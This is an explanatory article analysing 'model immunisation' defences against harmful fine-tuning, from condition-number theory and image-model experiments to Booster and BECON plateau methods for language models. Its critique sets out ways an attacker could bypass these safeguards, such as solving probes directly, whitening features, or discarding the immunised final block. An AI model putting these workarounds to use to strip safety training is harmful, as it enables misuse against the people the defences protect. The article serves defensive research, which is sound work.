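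The error affects the explanation of when immunisation is possible, but not the training algorithm, which works directly with the singular values of θᵀKθ. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the formula that the strength of immunisation depends on the angles between the singular vectors of K_P and those of K_H, and they repeat this in the slides for their conference talk. They write that no θ can both maximise the harmful κ and minimise the primary κ if the singular vectors, ordered by singular value, line up perfectly.

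### The limit on what θ can achieve

Zheng and colleagues measure success by the relative immunisation ratio:

RIR = [κ(H_H) / κ(K_H)] ÷ [κ(H_P) / κ(K_P)]

The first bracket is the factor by which the extractor worsens the harmful task's condition number, and the second is the same factor for the primary task. The RIR is 1 for the raw inputs and should be far above 1 for an effective immunisation.

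How high RIR can go for a given pair of tasks is a question the paper leaves open. The following derivation is not taken from it. Suppose K_P, K_H and θ are all invertible. Write K_P^(1/2) for the symmetric matrix with positive singular values whose square is K_P, and K_P^(−1/2) for its inverse. From here on, M stands for

M = K_P^(−1/2) K_H K_P^(−1/2)

and not for the matrix in the faulty proof. With A = K_P^(1/2)θ, the two Hessians become

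H_P = AᵀA and H_H = AᵀMA

Take any vector v of length one. The harmful curvature along it is vᵀH_Hv = (Av)ᵀM(Av), which lies between σmin(M)·‖Av‖² and σmax(M)·‖Av‖². But ‖Av‖² is vᵀH_Pv, the primary curvature along the same v. So the largest harmful curvature is at most σmax(M) times the largest primary curvature, and the smallest is at least σmin(M) times the smallest primary curvature. Dividing one by the other gives

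κ(H_H) ≤ κ(M) · κ(H_P)

No linear extractor can make the attacker's condition number more than κ(M) times the legitimate user's. A defender who wants a condition number of 10,000 on the harmful task and 100 on the primary task therefore needs a pair of tasks with κ(M) of at least 100.

κ(M) has a simple meaning. For every direction in the space of inputs, divide the spread of the harmful data by the spread of the primary data. The largest such ratio divided by the smallest is κ(M). Immunisation needs directions in which the harmful data are relatively strong and others in which they are relatively weak.

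Putting the inequality into the definition of RIR gives its upper limit:

RIR ≤ κ(M) · κ(K_P) / κ(K_H)

The extractor θ = K_P^(−1/2) reaches the limit because it makes both A and H_P the identity and H_H equal to M. This transformation, which statisticians call whitening, rescales and mixes the inputs so that the primary data have the same spread in every direction. It is a common way to prepare data for ordinary purposes, and computing it requires no harmful data.

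Three pairs of tasks show how widely the limit varies:

| K_P | K_H | κ(M) | κ(K_P) | κ(K_H) | Highest RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 4) | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| any K | the same K | 1 | κ(K) | κ(K) | 1 |
| diag(100, 1) | diag(1.1, 1) | 90.9 | 100 | 1.1 | about 8,260 |

For the first pair, the ratio of harmful to primary spread is 1/4 along one axis and 4 along the other, so κ(M) is 16. Whitening lowers the primary κ from 4 to 1 and raises the harmful κ from 4 to 16.

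When the covariances are identical, H_H equals H_P for every θ, so RIR is always 1. This can easily happen because the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels. For example, if the legitimate task is to sort a set of photographs by the objects in them and the harmful task is to sort the same photographs by who appears in them, no linear extractor can slow one probe more than the other, as measured by κ. The same is true if one covariance is a multiple of the other.

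### Angles and sizes

Immunisation is possible even when the singular vectors align, as the third pair in the table shows. Both matrices are diagonal with the larger entry first, so their singular vectors align perfectly in order of size, yet RIR can exceed 8,000. The remark by Zheng and colleagues is literally true, but only because no θ maximises the harmful κ. A defender can always raise it further by shrinking some feature, whether or not the vectors align.

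Alignment does block immunisation when K_H has a larger condition number than K_P. Let K_P = diag(p, 1) and K_H = diag(h, 1), with p and h both at least 1. The highest RIR is (p/h)² if p is larger than h, and 1 otherwise. Swapping the two tasks in the third pair therefore lowers the limit from about 8,260 to 1. In the swapped version, the attacker's κ is already 100 on the raw inputs, against 1.1 for the legitimate user, and no extractor can increase the legitimate user's advantage.

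The effect of the angle is clearest when both tasks have the same singular values. Suppose K_P = diag(4, 1) and K_H is the same matrix rotated by some angle. The highest possible RIR is 1 with no rotation, 4.3 at 30°, 7.6 at 45° and 16 at 90°, which gives the first pair in the table. The limit therefore depends on both the singular values and the angle, and κ(M) reflects both.

If K_P is not invertible, the defender may be able to raise the harmful κ without limit while leaving the primary κ unchanged. For example, if the corner pixels are always black in the primary pictures, the primary data have no spread in those directions. If the harmful pictures use the corners, the defender can scale down the corner pixels as much as desired to raise the harmful κ. The primary κ stays the same because the definition of κ here ignores singular values of zero. However, any legitimate task that needs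 the corners will suffer as much as the harmful one.

At the opposite extreme, all the harmful inputs lie along a single line, which favours the attacker. H_H then has at most one non-zero singular value, so its κ is 1 for every θ that does not map the inputs to zero.

### What a high RIR can hide

RIR combines a change the defender wants with another that only helps legitimate users, so very different extractors can have the same score. The next table compares three extractors for K_P = diag(100, 1) and K_H = diag(1.1, 1). Its last column gives the number of steps until the attacker's convergence bound reaches 1% of its starting value.

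| θ | Primary κ | Harmful κ | RIR | Steps in the harmful bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (raw inputs) | 100 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| diag(0.1, 1) (whitening) | 1 | 90.9 | about 8,260 | 417 |
| diag(1, 100) | 100 | 9,091 | about 8,260 | about 41,900 |

After whitening, the harmful task is still slightly better conditioned than the primary task was on the raw inputs. A factor of 100 in the RIR comes from making the primary task easier. The last extractor leaves the primary task unchanged and affects only the harmful one, increasing the attacker's steps by another factor of 100.

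This exchange is always possible. Condition (b) allows the primary κ to be as high as κ(K_P), so the harmful κ can be as high as κ(M)·κ(K_P), which is κ(K_H) multiplied by exactly the factor that limits RIR. To reach this value, the defender whitens the inputs and then stretches the direction in which the harmful data are relatively strongest. Finding that direction requires harmful data, or at least a good estimate of K_H.

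A high RIR doesn't even guarantee that the harmful task has become harder. If K_H is changed to diag(20, 1) and K_P stays at diag(100, 1), whitening lowers the harmful κ from 20 to 5, so the attacker's problem becomes better conditioned and the model fails condition (a). RIR is still 25, because the primary κ has fallen from 100 to 1. Readers therefore need the two brackets of RIR as well as the ratio, and Zheng and colleagues report all three. On house-price data, for example, their trained extractor reached an RIR of about 356 by raising the harmful κ about 19-fold and cutting the primary κ to about a twentieth of its original value.

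These limits all apply to linear extractors. A nonlinear network can treat harmful inputs differently from primary ones, so a single matrix θ no longer links the two sets of features, and κ(M) for the raw inputs sets no upper limit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the linear setting limits how far their theory applies in practice, and they test deep networks experimentally.

### What κ leaves out

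The convergence bound is only an upper bound, so even a very large harmful κ may not slow the attacker down. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, call a large κ "necessary but not sufficient" for slow training. For example, the extractor diag(1, 100) from the last table has harmful curvatures of 1.1 along the first feature and 10,000 along the second. If the harmful labels depend only on the second input, a probe that starts with zero weights already has the optimal weight on the first feature. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/10,000 (leaving out the factor of 2, as before) then reaches the optimum in one step, even though κ is 9,091.

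The defender cannot determine this from the Hessian, which doesn't contain the labels. The defender also doesn't control K_H, because the attacker chooses the harmful examples after release and can select or reweight them to spread more evenly across the features. An extractor tuned to one sample of harmful inputs may be much less effective against another.

### Solving the probe directly

There is a more basic objection. The condition number governs gradient descent and similar first-order methods, which learn about the loss only through its slope. A least-squares probe doesn't need them. Setting the gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations, whose solution is

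w⋆ = (θᵀK_Hθ)⁻¹ θᵀX_Hᵀy

where X_H holds the harmful inputs. With 1,000 features, Gaussian elimination solves this system in about a third of a billion multiplications, which take an ordinary laptop less than a second. The count is the same whether κ is 1 or 10,000.

The attacker gives up nothing by taking this route. An appendix to *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) works this out for ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖W‖² on large weights. If H is the Hessian including the penalty and B = I − ηH, then gradient descent from zero arrives after t steps at

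Wₜ = (I − Bᵗ) W⋆

where W⋆ is the direct solution. For a stable learning rate, Bᵗ shrinks to zero, so both methods end at the same classifier. A large κ means that Bᵗ shrinks slowly along the flattest direction, and someone who computes W⋆ directly never encounters Bᵗ.

Researchers already fit probes this way for reasons unrelated to security. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of image models, uses a linear decoder to predict, from a model's frozen features, 122 numbers describing the appearance of a small image patch. The decoder is fitted by adding up the covariances and solving the resulting equations. The features are first standardised by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which alone restores any feature that a defender has only shrunk.

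Without standardising, the ridge penalty can keep the weight on a shrunken feature too small. That study sets λ to 0.001. If an isolated feature has a curvature of 0.0001, a direct solution recovers only 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9%, of the weight the feature needs. After standardising, the curvature is 1 and the solution recovers 99.9%. Standardising each feature separately won't undo an extractor that has mixed the features, but an attacker can whiten them using the harmful data and bring κ to 1, as the defender did with the primary data.

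Rounding errors somewhat limit the accuracy of direct solutions. As a rule of thumb, solving a linear system loses about log₁₀ κ decimal digits of accuracy. Double-precision arithmetic has roughly 16 digits, so a κ of 9,091 loses about four and leaves about twelve. A defender would need a κ approaching 10¹⁶ to defeat a direct solver this way.

Methods such as conjugate gradients fall between the two extremes. They use only slopes, but they also use the slopes from earlier steps to choose each new direction. Without rounding errors, conjugate gradients solve a least-squares problem with D features in at most D steps, whatever the value of κ. In the two-feature examples above, they need at most two steps instead of 41,900.

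In the least-squares setting that the theory covers, κ therefore offers little protection against an attacker who chooses a suitable solver. The objection is weaker in other settings. A probe with a classification loss such as cross-entropy has no one-step formula, and an attacker who trains all the weights of a language model can't store the Hessian or solve equations with it. Optimisers that use curvature may not help either. Rosati and colleagues tuned several on a small classification problem, and none was effective after their own defence had reshaped the loss.

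## Training a model to have a badly conditioned harmful task

For a linear extractor, whitening the inputs and then stretching one direction gives the best possible result. Deep networks have no such formula, so Zheng and colleagues train the extractor. They add two terms to the usual training loss, one that lowers the primary task's condition number and one that raises the harmful task's. They tested the method on linear extractors and two image-recognition networks.

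### Two substitutes for κ

Gradient descent is unreliable on κ itself because κ can jump. The matrix diag(1, ε) has a condition number of 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. At ε = 0, only one non-zero singular value is left and κ drops to 1. Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, avoid this jump by replacing κ with a smoother quantity. For a matrix S with singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₚ, zeros included, it is

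R_well(S) = ½σ₁² − (1/2p)(σ₁² + … + σₚ²)

R_well is half the difference between the largest squared singular value and the average one. For a nonzero matrix, it equals zero only if all the singular values are equal, which means κ = 1. A gradient step on R_well shrinks the largest singular value and slightly increases the others.

Nenov and colleagues wanted to make networks less sensitive to noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their strongest setting cut the κ of a network's first layer from 43 to 1.5. Accuracy on very noisy images rose from 71.9% to 84.3%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 98.4% to 96.5%.

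To raise κ, Zheng and colleagues compare the average with the smallest singular value instead:

R_ill(S) = 1 / [(1/2k)(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) − ½σₖ²]

Here k is the number of non-zero singular values and σₖ is the smallest of them. Training lowers R_ill by increasing the difference in the denominator. A gradient step decreases σₖ and increases the others, so κ rises.

The value of R_ill is a poor guide to κ. For diag(1, ε), it falls only from 4.04 to 4 as ε shrinks from 0.1 towards zero, while κ grows from 10 without limit. Zheng and colleagues prove that 1/log κ is at most σ₁² · R_ill, but σ₁² · R_ill is always greater than 2, so this bound can never guarantee a κ above √e, or about 1.65. The method therefore depends on the direction of R_ill's gradient, which does point towards a higher κ.

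### One update of the extractor

The training objective has one term for each of the three conditions in the definition of an immunised model:

min over θ and ω of λ_H · R_ill(H_H) + λ_P · R_well(H_P) + ℒ_P(θ, ω)

As before, θ is the extractor, and H_H and H_P are the Hessians of the harmful and primary probes. The primary task has final layer ω and loss ℒ_P, and λ_H and λ_P are constants. The defender needs examples of harmful inputs but not their labels, because H_H doesn't depend on labels.

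Each round begins with an ordinary gradient step on ω. The algorithm then computes both Hessians and updates the extractor:

θ ← θ − η∇ℒ_P − ηλ_P K_P⁻¹∇R_well(H_P) − ηλ_H K_H⁻¹∇R_ill(H_H)

All three gradients are with respect to θ. The inverse covariances K_P⁻¹ and K_H⁻¹ are there because the regularisers act on H, while the defender can change only θ. Let G be the gradient of either regulariser with respect to H. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to θ is 2KθG, and multiplying by K⁻¹ leaves 2θG. If a stands for η times the regulariser's constant, the step takes θ to θ(I − 2aG), and the Hessian becomes

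(I − 2aG) H (I − 2aG)

G has the same singular vectors as H, so this step rescales each singular value of H separately and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Without K⁻¹, the change in H would contain θᵀK²θ, whose singular vectors usually differ from those of H. The step would then change the singular vectors as well, and might not increase κ.

The R_well step multiplies the largest singular value of H_P by (1 − 2a(1 − 1/D)σ₁)² and every other one by (1 + 2aσᵢ/D)², where D is the number of features. The R_ill step shrinks the smallest singular value of H_H and increases the rest. In code, a special layer applies the inverse covariance during backpropagation, so the whole update takes a single backward pass.

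### A guarantee for each term alone

Zheng and colleagues prove that a step on R_well alone lowers the primary κ if the largest singular value of H_P is unique, and that a step on R_ill alone raises the harmful κ if the smallest singular value of H_H is unique. Both results require a step size within a stated range.

The theorem holds for small enough steps, but the range of a it allows for R_well is too wide. Suppose K_P = diag(4, 1) and θ is the identity, so the primary κ is 4. The theorem allows any a below 0.5. With a = 0.05, the step lowers κ to 2.3. With a = 0.24, κ rises to 240 because the step overshoots, shrinking the larger singular value from 4 to 0.0064 while the smaller grows from 1 to 1.54.

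A larger gap is that the algorithm never takes either step alone. It adds both to the gradient of the task loss, and all three change the same θ. The next table adds a harmful task with K_H = diag(2, 1) to the example, uses a = 0.05 for both regularisers, and leaves out the task loss.

| Update | Primary κ | Harmful κ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 |
| R_well only | 2.32 | 1.16 |
| R_ill only | 6.68 | 3.34 |
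| both | 4.14 | 2.07 |

Each regulariser alone moves its own task's κ in the right direction, in line with the theorem, but moves the other task's κ in the wrong direction. Together they almost cancel out, and the primary κ ends up slightly higher than it began. The RIR is still 1, although the limit for this pair of tasks is 4. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees may not both hold when the regularisers are used together, and that the balance depends on choosing the constants well.

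These constants are difficult to choose because both regularisers depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying H by 10 leaves κ unchanged but makes R_well a hundred times larger and R_ill a hundred times smaller. Zheng and colleagues start from constants that give the two gradients similar sizes and then try small multiples of them. The resulting ratio of λ_H to λ_P ranges from 10⁵ for house prices to 10¹⁴ for the larger of their two deep networks.

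### House prices and handwritten digits

The first test uses records of house sales with 79 features each. The harmful task is to predict the sale prices of houses in one type of residential zone, and the primary task is to predict the lot sizes of the other houses. The second test uses MNIST, where each digit defines a yes-or-no classification task. Taking one digit's task as harmful and another's as primary gives 90 pairs.

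Zheng and colleagues compare their method with three others. One minimises R_ill and ignores the primary task. Another, a version of IMMA, simulates the attacker's probe and raises its loss. The third, "direct κ", uses gradient descent to minimise the primary κ minus the harmful κ. The table gives the factor by which each method changes the two condition numbers relative to the raw inputs, with MNIST results averaged over all 90 pairs.

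| Method | Houses: harmful κ | Houses: primary κ | Houses: RIR | MNIST: harmful κ | MNIST: primary κ | MNIST: RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill only | × 90.0 | × 72.4 | 1.2 | × 14.8 | × 8.7 | 1.9 |
| IMMA | × 7.1 | × 3.5 | 2.0 | × 4.5 | × 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct κ | × 1.5 | × 0.016 | 92.6 | × 3.2 | × 0.76 | 69.7 |
| Full method | × 18.9 | × 0.053 | 356 | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | 70.0 |

R_ill alone gave the attacker the worst-conditioned problem in both tests, but the legitimate user's problem became almost as badly conditioned. On house prices, direct κ reached an RIR of 92.6 almost entirely by making the primary task easier, and the harmful κ rose by only half. Only the full method changed both condition numbers substantially in the intended directions.

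On MNIST, direct κ and the full method had nearly the same average RIR, but direct κ was much less reliable. Its standard deviation was 54, compared with 3.3 for the full method, and it failed on 32 of the 90 pairs. The full method succeeded on all 90, IMMA on one and R_ill alone on none. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test because the covariance matrices have no inverse, since some pixels at the edge of MNIST pictures are always black. The code approximates an inverse by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting.

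Zheng and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the house-price probes to see whether a higher κ slowed it. At every step they used the learning rate that lowered the loss most, because a poorly chosen fixed rate could have hidden the effect of κ. Both the full method and direct κ slowed the harmful probe and sped up the primary one, compared with probing the raw inputs. The full method slowed the harmful probe more than direct κ did. IMMA slowed both probes, and so did R_ill on its own.

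This test measures how far the probe's weights are from their best values, which can exaggerate the attacker's difficulty because an attacker needs only a low loss. In the earlier two-weight example, ℒ = ½(100a² + b²), the first step removes about half of the squared distance to the optimum but 99% of the loss. If the remaining error in the weights lies along flat directions, it may hardly affect the predictions.

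### Two deep networks

For deep networks, Zheng and colleagues start from models already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The primary task is classifying ImageNet images. Two harmless datasets, Stanford Cars and Country211, stand in for harmful ones. Stanford Cars has 16,185 pictures of 196 car models, and Country211 has photographs from 211 countries, with 150 training pictures per country.

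The defender retrains the last two blocks of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and only the final block of ViT, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. Training takes two or three passes over the harmful dataset. The RIR now uses the original trained network as its baseline instead of the raw inputs, so an RIR of 1 means no change from that network.

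| Network and harmful task | Harmful κ | Primary κ | RIR | RIR, direct κ | RIR, IMMA | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18, Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT, Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 26.4 | 0.70 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT, Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 16.5 | 0.85 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

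The full method has the highest RIR in every row, but the increase in the harmful κ is a better measure of protection. If the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, a probe that took an hour to train on the original ResNet18 would take about 2.4 hours on the version immunised against Cars. For the ViT immunised against Country211, an hour of training would become about 21 hours. Both slowdowns are much smaller than the hundredfold slowdown that would make fine-tuning impractical for an attacker with modest resources.

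R_ill alone again pushed the harmful κ higher in most cases. On ViT with Country211, it raised the harmful κ by a factor of 69, but it also raised the primary κ by a factor of 64.

ResNet18 lost 5.9 points of ImageNet accuracy when the harmful task was Cars and 3.2 points when it was Country211. With Cars, the baselines lost 4.4 to 4.7 points, so most of that loss may not be specific to the full method. ViT became slightly more accurate after immunisation, but direct κ also raised its accuracy, to 82.51% and 82.79%. The extra training may explain the gain better than the change in conditioning.

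The scores may also be somewhat optimistic. Zheng and colleagues chose when to stop training using RIR and test accuracy, two of the measures they report. For the linear models, they tried several learning rates and reported the best result. The main text gives 100 passes over the data for the house-price test, but the appendix gives 1,000, so anyone repeating the test will have to choose between them.

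### The attacker's accuracy on Cars

A more direct test trains new final layers on the Cars pictures and tracks their accuracy on unseen pictures during training. On both networks, the final layer on the fully immunised extractor learned more slowly and was less accurate than with any other method compared. This is the paper's best evidence that immunisation hinders an attacker on a deep network, because the attacker wants high accuracy.

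The lower accuracy could come from slow learning, but retraining part of a deep network can also remove information about cars, and then even a perfectly fitted probe would do worse. Solving for the probe directly, without gradient descent, would help separate the two explanations. If that restored the accuracy, then conditioning caused the drop. The paper doesn't include this test. It also doesn't give the learning rate for these probes, so a better-tuned attack might narrow the gap.

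### What 100 pictures can measure

Zheng and colleagues cite memory limits and compute the deep networks' condition numbers, κ, on 20 random groups of 100 pictures each, then average the results. But ResNet18 produces 512 features per picture and ViT produces 768. With only 100 pictures in each group, at least 412 of ResNet18's singular values and 668 of ViT's must be zero.

Since κ here ignores zeros, it is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of at most 100 remaining values. These are also the nonzero singular values of the 100 × 100 matrix of inner products between the pictures' features, so the measured κ describes how the features of those 100 pictures relate to one another. It does not reflect directions in which the sample has no spread, although a probe trained on the full dataset has to learn along those directions too.

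An idealised calculation shows how large the error can be. If the 512 features are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the true κ is 1, but random-matrix theory predicts that a sample of 100 pictures gives about 6.7. If a defender then shrinks half of the features a hundredfold, the true κ rises to 10,000 but the sample value only to about 19, because the 256 large features are enough to account for nearly all the differences between 100 pictures.

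The κ computed from one group can also be too large. If two pictures in the group are almost identical, one singular value is close to zero, which makes κ very large. The same pair would barely affect the curvature in a dataset with many more pictures than features.

The RIR values for ResNet18 and ViT are therefore weak evidence about how long a full fine-tuning run would take, and they could be too high or too low. A complete calculation need not use much memory. The Hessian for ResNet18's probe has 512 × 512 entries, which take about 2 megabytes in double precision, and a program can build it up from small batches of images. For a probe trained with cross-entropy, this matrix would still only approximate the curvature, because the curvature also depends on the probe's current predictions.

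### Attacks left untested

Every attack in the paper is a linear probe on the network's final features, and no experiment involves a language model. Cars and holiday photographs stand in for harmful data, which lets researchers test the method safely but doesn't show whether dangerous abilities depend on features that a defender can separate from useful ones. In a talk on the work, Zheng and colleagues describe it as a first step towards a principled understanding of immunisation.

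A harmful task that starts out badly conditioned may not stay that way once an attacker begins changing the extractor. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* makes the related objection that protection from condition-number regularisers is not guaranteed to persist.

The attacker may not need to retrain the extractor. In the ViT experiments, immunisation changes only the final block, so the features entering that block are the same as in the original network. An attacker can discard the final block and fit a probe to these earlier features. Their condition number is unchanged, though they may be somewhat less useful for recognising cars.

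## Plateaus: keeping harmful gradients small as well

A large κ doesn't necessarily slow an attacker, because most of the harmful loss may lie along steep directions. The two-weight example ℒ(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²) has κ = 100, but one step from a = b = 1 with a learning rate of 1/100 cuts the loss from 50.5 to about 0.49. An attacker may not need the roughly 230 further steps it takes to remove 99% of the remaining loss.

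Training that starts at a = 0 and b = 1 is slow from the first step, although κ and the learning rate are the same. The first step lowers the loss only from 0.5 to 0.49, and each later step removes another 2% of what remains. This difference can be predicted from the gradient before training, because its length is about 100 at the first starting point and 1 at the second. Half the squared length of the gradient, divided by the excess loss, is about 99 in the first case and 1 in the second. For a quadratic loss, this ratio is the average curvature, with each direction weighted by its share of the excess loss. Learning is slow when the ratio is close to σmin.

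Nguyen and colleagues therefore want a plateau as well as a high κ, so that the released weights lie where the harmful loss is high but its gradient is small. Their method, BECON, combines both aims and, unlike the work of Zheng and colleagues, targets language models.

### Bounds on both sides

Their theorem assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and a loss whose curvature lies between two positive numbers, σmin and σmax, in every direction at every point. Write Eₜ for the excess loss after t steps and gₜ for the length of the gradient at that point. For any learning rate η below 2/σmax,

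Eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ E₀ + [(ησmax − 1)² / (2σmax)] · Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ gᵢ²

At η = 1/σmax the second term vanishes, which leaves the familiar convergence bound, now for the loss instead of the distance. The new part is a lower bound, which holds if κ is above 2 and η is at least 1/(κσmax):

Eₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ E₀ − (η − 1/(κσmax)) · (1 − 1/κ²) · Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁻ⁱ⁾ gᵢ²

A similar formula covers smaller learning rates. The sums here run from i = 0 to t. The printed theorem starts them at i = 1, but the proof produces a term for i = 0, and the bound is false without that term. In the two-weight example, the printed bound would put the loss after one step at 49 or more, but the actual loss is 0.49.

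The first term of the lower bound is a share of the initial excess loss that shrinks slowly if κ is large. The second term subtracts an amount that grows with the gradients along the attacker's path. When this amount exceeds the first term, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, since the excess loss can't be negative. This happens immediately at the starting point a = b = 1, where the bound is 49 − 99 = −50. From a = 0 and b = 1, the bound after one step is 0.475, close to the true value of 0.490, but it turns negative at the 41st step, when 44% of the loss remains.

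κ contributes less to this result than the formula suggests. The proof begins with a simpler fact, that one step lowers the loss by at most η(1 − ησmin/2)g². Adding up these amounts from a = 0 and b = 1 gives the exact loss at every step. The powers of 1 − 1/κ appear only later, when the proof replaces part of the gradient term with a multiple of the excess loss, which loosens the bound. Curvature still matters because η has to stay below 2/σmax. What slows the attacker is thus a small gradient together with a large σmax, and the gradient has to stay small along the whole path, whereas a defender directly controls only the starting point.

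### What a plateau requires

The same paper proves a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition:

½‖∇ℒ‖² ≥ σmin(ℒ − ℒ⋆)

If the excess loss is 2 and the gradient has length 0.01, then σmin is at most 0.000025. With a σmax of 1, κ is at least 40,000. Under the theorem's assumptions, a plateau far above the minimum therefore requires a tiny σmin. A tiny σmin doesn't guarantee a plateau, as the starting point a = b = 1 shows, so the plateau is the stronger requirement for a fixed σmax.

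If the defender only scales down the whole harmful loss, σmax shrinks too, and an attacker can cancel the smaller gradients with a larger learning rate. Adam largely does this automatically, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. When the attacker can choose the learning rate, a plateau slows training only if some other direction is steep enough to make larger steps unstable. This requirement is a better argument for combining the two aims than the powers of 1 − 1/κ in the lower bound.

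A gradient is also small near a minimum, so a model with a small harmful gradient might already have learned the harmful task. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues answer this objection with the inequality above. A small gradient proves that the excess loss is small only if σmin is not close to zero, and BECON tries to push σmin down. The loss can therefore stay high where the gradient is small, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will. To keep the loss high, they rely on ordinary safety training, which runs alongside the other terms and teaches the model to refuse. Before any attack, the harmful score (the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags as harmful) was 0.67% for BECON and 0.81% for a model with ordinary safety training alone.

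### Booster: shrinking the first harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, had already trained models to have small harmful gradients, without a theory of convergence. They had fine-tuning services in mind. Their objective is

min over w of f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αv)], where v = ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖

Here f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. The bracket is how much one simulated attack step of length α would lower h. For a short step the decrease is about α‖∇h‖, so minimising it flattens h around the released weights.

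The exact gradient of this objective includes the Hessian, because v depends on w. Booster leaves that part out, much as TAR does, but the omission matters less here because the update keeps the difference between the harmful gradients at two points a distance α apart. For a short step, this difference is about αHv, where H is the Hessian of the harmful loss, so the update still contains the curvature along the attacker's direction. Each update needs three gradients, which roughly triples the time for safety training.

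Training Llama-2-7B on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful, gave a harmful score of 33.7% after ordinary safety training and 8.3% after Booster. With 2,500 examples, the scores were 75.3% and 50.9%. Booster is sensitive to α, the length of the simulated step. Increasing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%. Huang and colleagues also tried maximising the harmful loss after the simulated step, but the model collapsed into repeating a single word.

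Booster's plateau has a low harmful loss. Ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. At these losses, the typical probability of each token in a harmful answer is about 2% after ordinary training and 18% after Booster. With Booster, the attacker therefore starts closer to the goal but descends more slowly, and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning the ordinary model had the lower harmful loss. Huang and colleagues call the low starting loss a strange phenomenon and offer only a guess about its cause. The low loss also weakens the link between plateaus and κ, because a small excess loss permits a small gradient without an extremely small σmin.

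The first stage of *Antibody* arrives at almost the same update as Booster from a different starting point. It defines sharpness as the largest drop in harmful loss within a fixed distance of the current weights, and looks for weights where sharpness is low and the model still refuses harmful requests. Its update differs from Booster's only in that the strength of the flattening term changes from step to step.

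### How BECON changes the weights

BECON adds two terms for curvature to a plateau term like Booster's:

min over θ of ℒ_align + λ₁ℒ_plateau + λ₂ min_k ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max_k ‖g_k‖²

The alignment loss ℒ_align is the ordinary loss on refusals. For the plateau term ℒ_plateau, the algorithm computes the gradient on a batch of harmful examples and takes a simulated step of length ρ = 0.1 against it. It then measures how much the loss on each example changes and gives more weight to the examples with the largest changes. With the published settings, an example whose loss changes by 1 more than another's gets about seven times as much weight. ℒ_plateau is the weighted average of the drops in loss. The pseudocode in the appendix omits these weights, so reproducing the method requires the main text or the released code.

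To approximate the Hessian in the curvature terms, Nguyen and colleagues start from the Gauss-Newton matrix, a common approximation that keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and ignores the curvature of the network itself. This matrix is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient for an answer drawn from the model's own predictions. Directions that strongly affect the predictions have large gradients and therefore high curvature.

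To estimate the matrix, the algorithm splits the harmful batch into K groups and computes the average gradient g_k of each. The main tests use a batch of 16 split into four groups of four. The estimate is the sum of the matrices g_k g_kᵀ, up to a constant factor. The sum's largest singular value is at least the largest ‖g_k‖², and if the gradients are linearly independent, its smallest non-zero singular value is at most the smallest ‖g_k‖². Raising the largest ‖g_k‖² and lowering the smallest therefore increases a lower bound on the estimate's condition number.

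Changing ‖g_k‖² also requires second derivatives, since its gradient is 2Hg_k. BECON approximates Hg_k by moving the weights a short distance along g_k, computing the gradient again, and dividing the change in the gradient by the distance. It does this only for the longest and shortest group gradients, so these terms add two backward passes to each update.

An estimate from four gradients has at most four non-zero curvatures, while a LoRA attack on a 7-billion-parameter model trains millions of weights. This sampling problem is more severe than the one in the ResNet18 and ViT experiments, so a high condition number for the estimate does not measure κ for the attacker's loss.

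### Raising a gradient while flattening the loss

In the released implementation, the labels are the real harmful answers instead of answers drawn from the model. Each g_k is then the gradient an attacker would follow when training on that group. One term of the objective lengthens the longest of these gradients, while the plateau term is meant to shorten the gradient of the whole batch.

Both aims can be met at once. At a = 0 and b = 1 in the two-weight example, the gradient is small even though the curvature along a is 100, because all of the remaining loss comes from b. Gradients from different groups of examples can also cancel. If two groups have gradients (10, 0.1) and (−10, 0.1), each has a length of about 10, but their average is (0, 0.1). Such a plateau would depend on the mixture of examples, so an attacker who trained only on examples like the first group's would get a large gradient.

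The relative strength of the terms also changes during training. The main tests use λ₁ = 5 and λ₃ = 0.1. For short steps, the plateau term pushes the weights by λ₁ρHv = 0.5Hv, where v is the direction of the harmful gradient. If the longest group gradient points the same way and has length g, the opposing push is 2λ₃gHv = 0.2gHv. The plateau term is therefore stronger when g is below 2.5. As the gradients shrink, the curvature terms weaken but the plateau term does not, which may explain why training doesn't simply make the harmful loss steeper.

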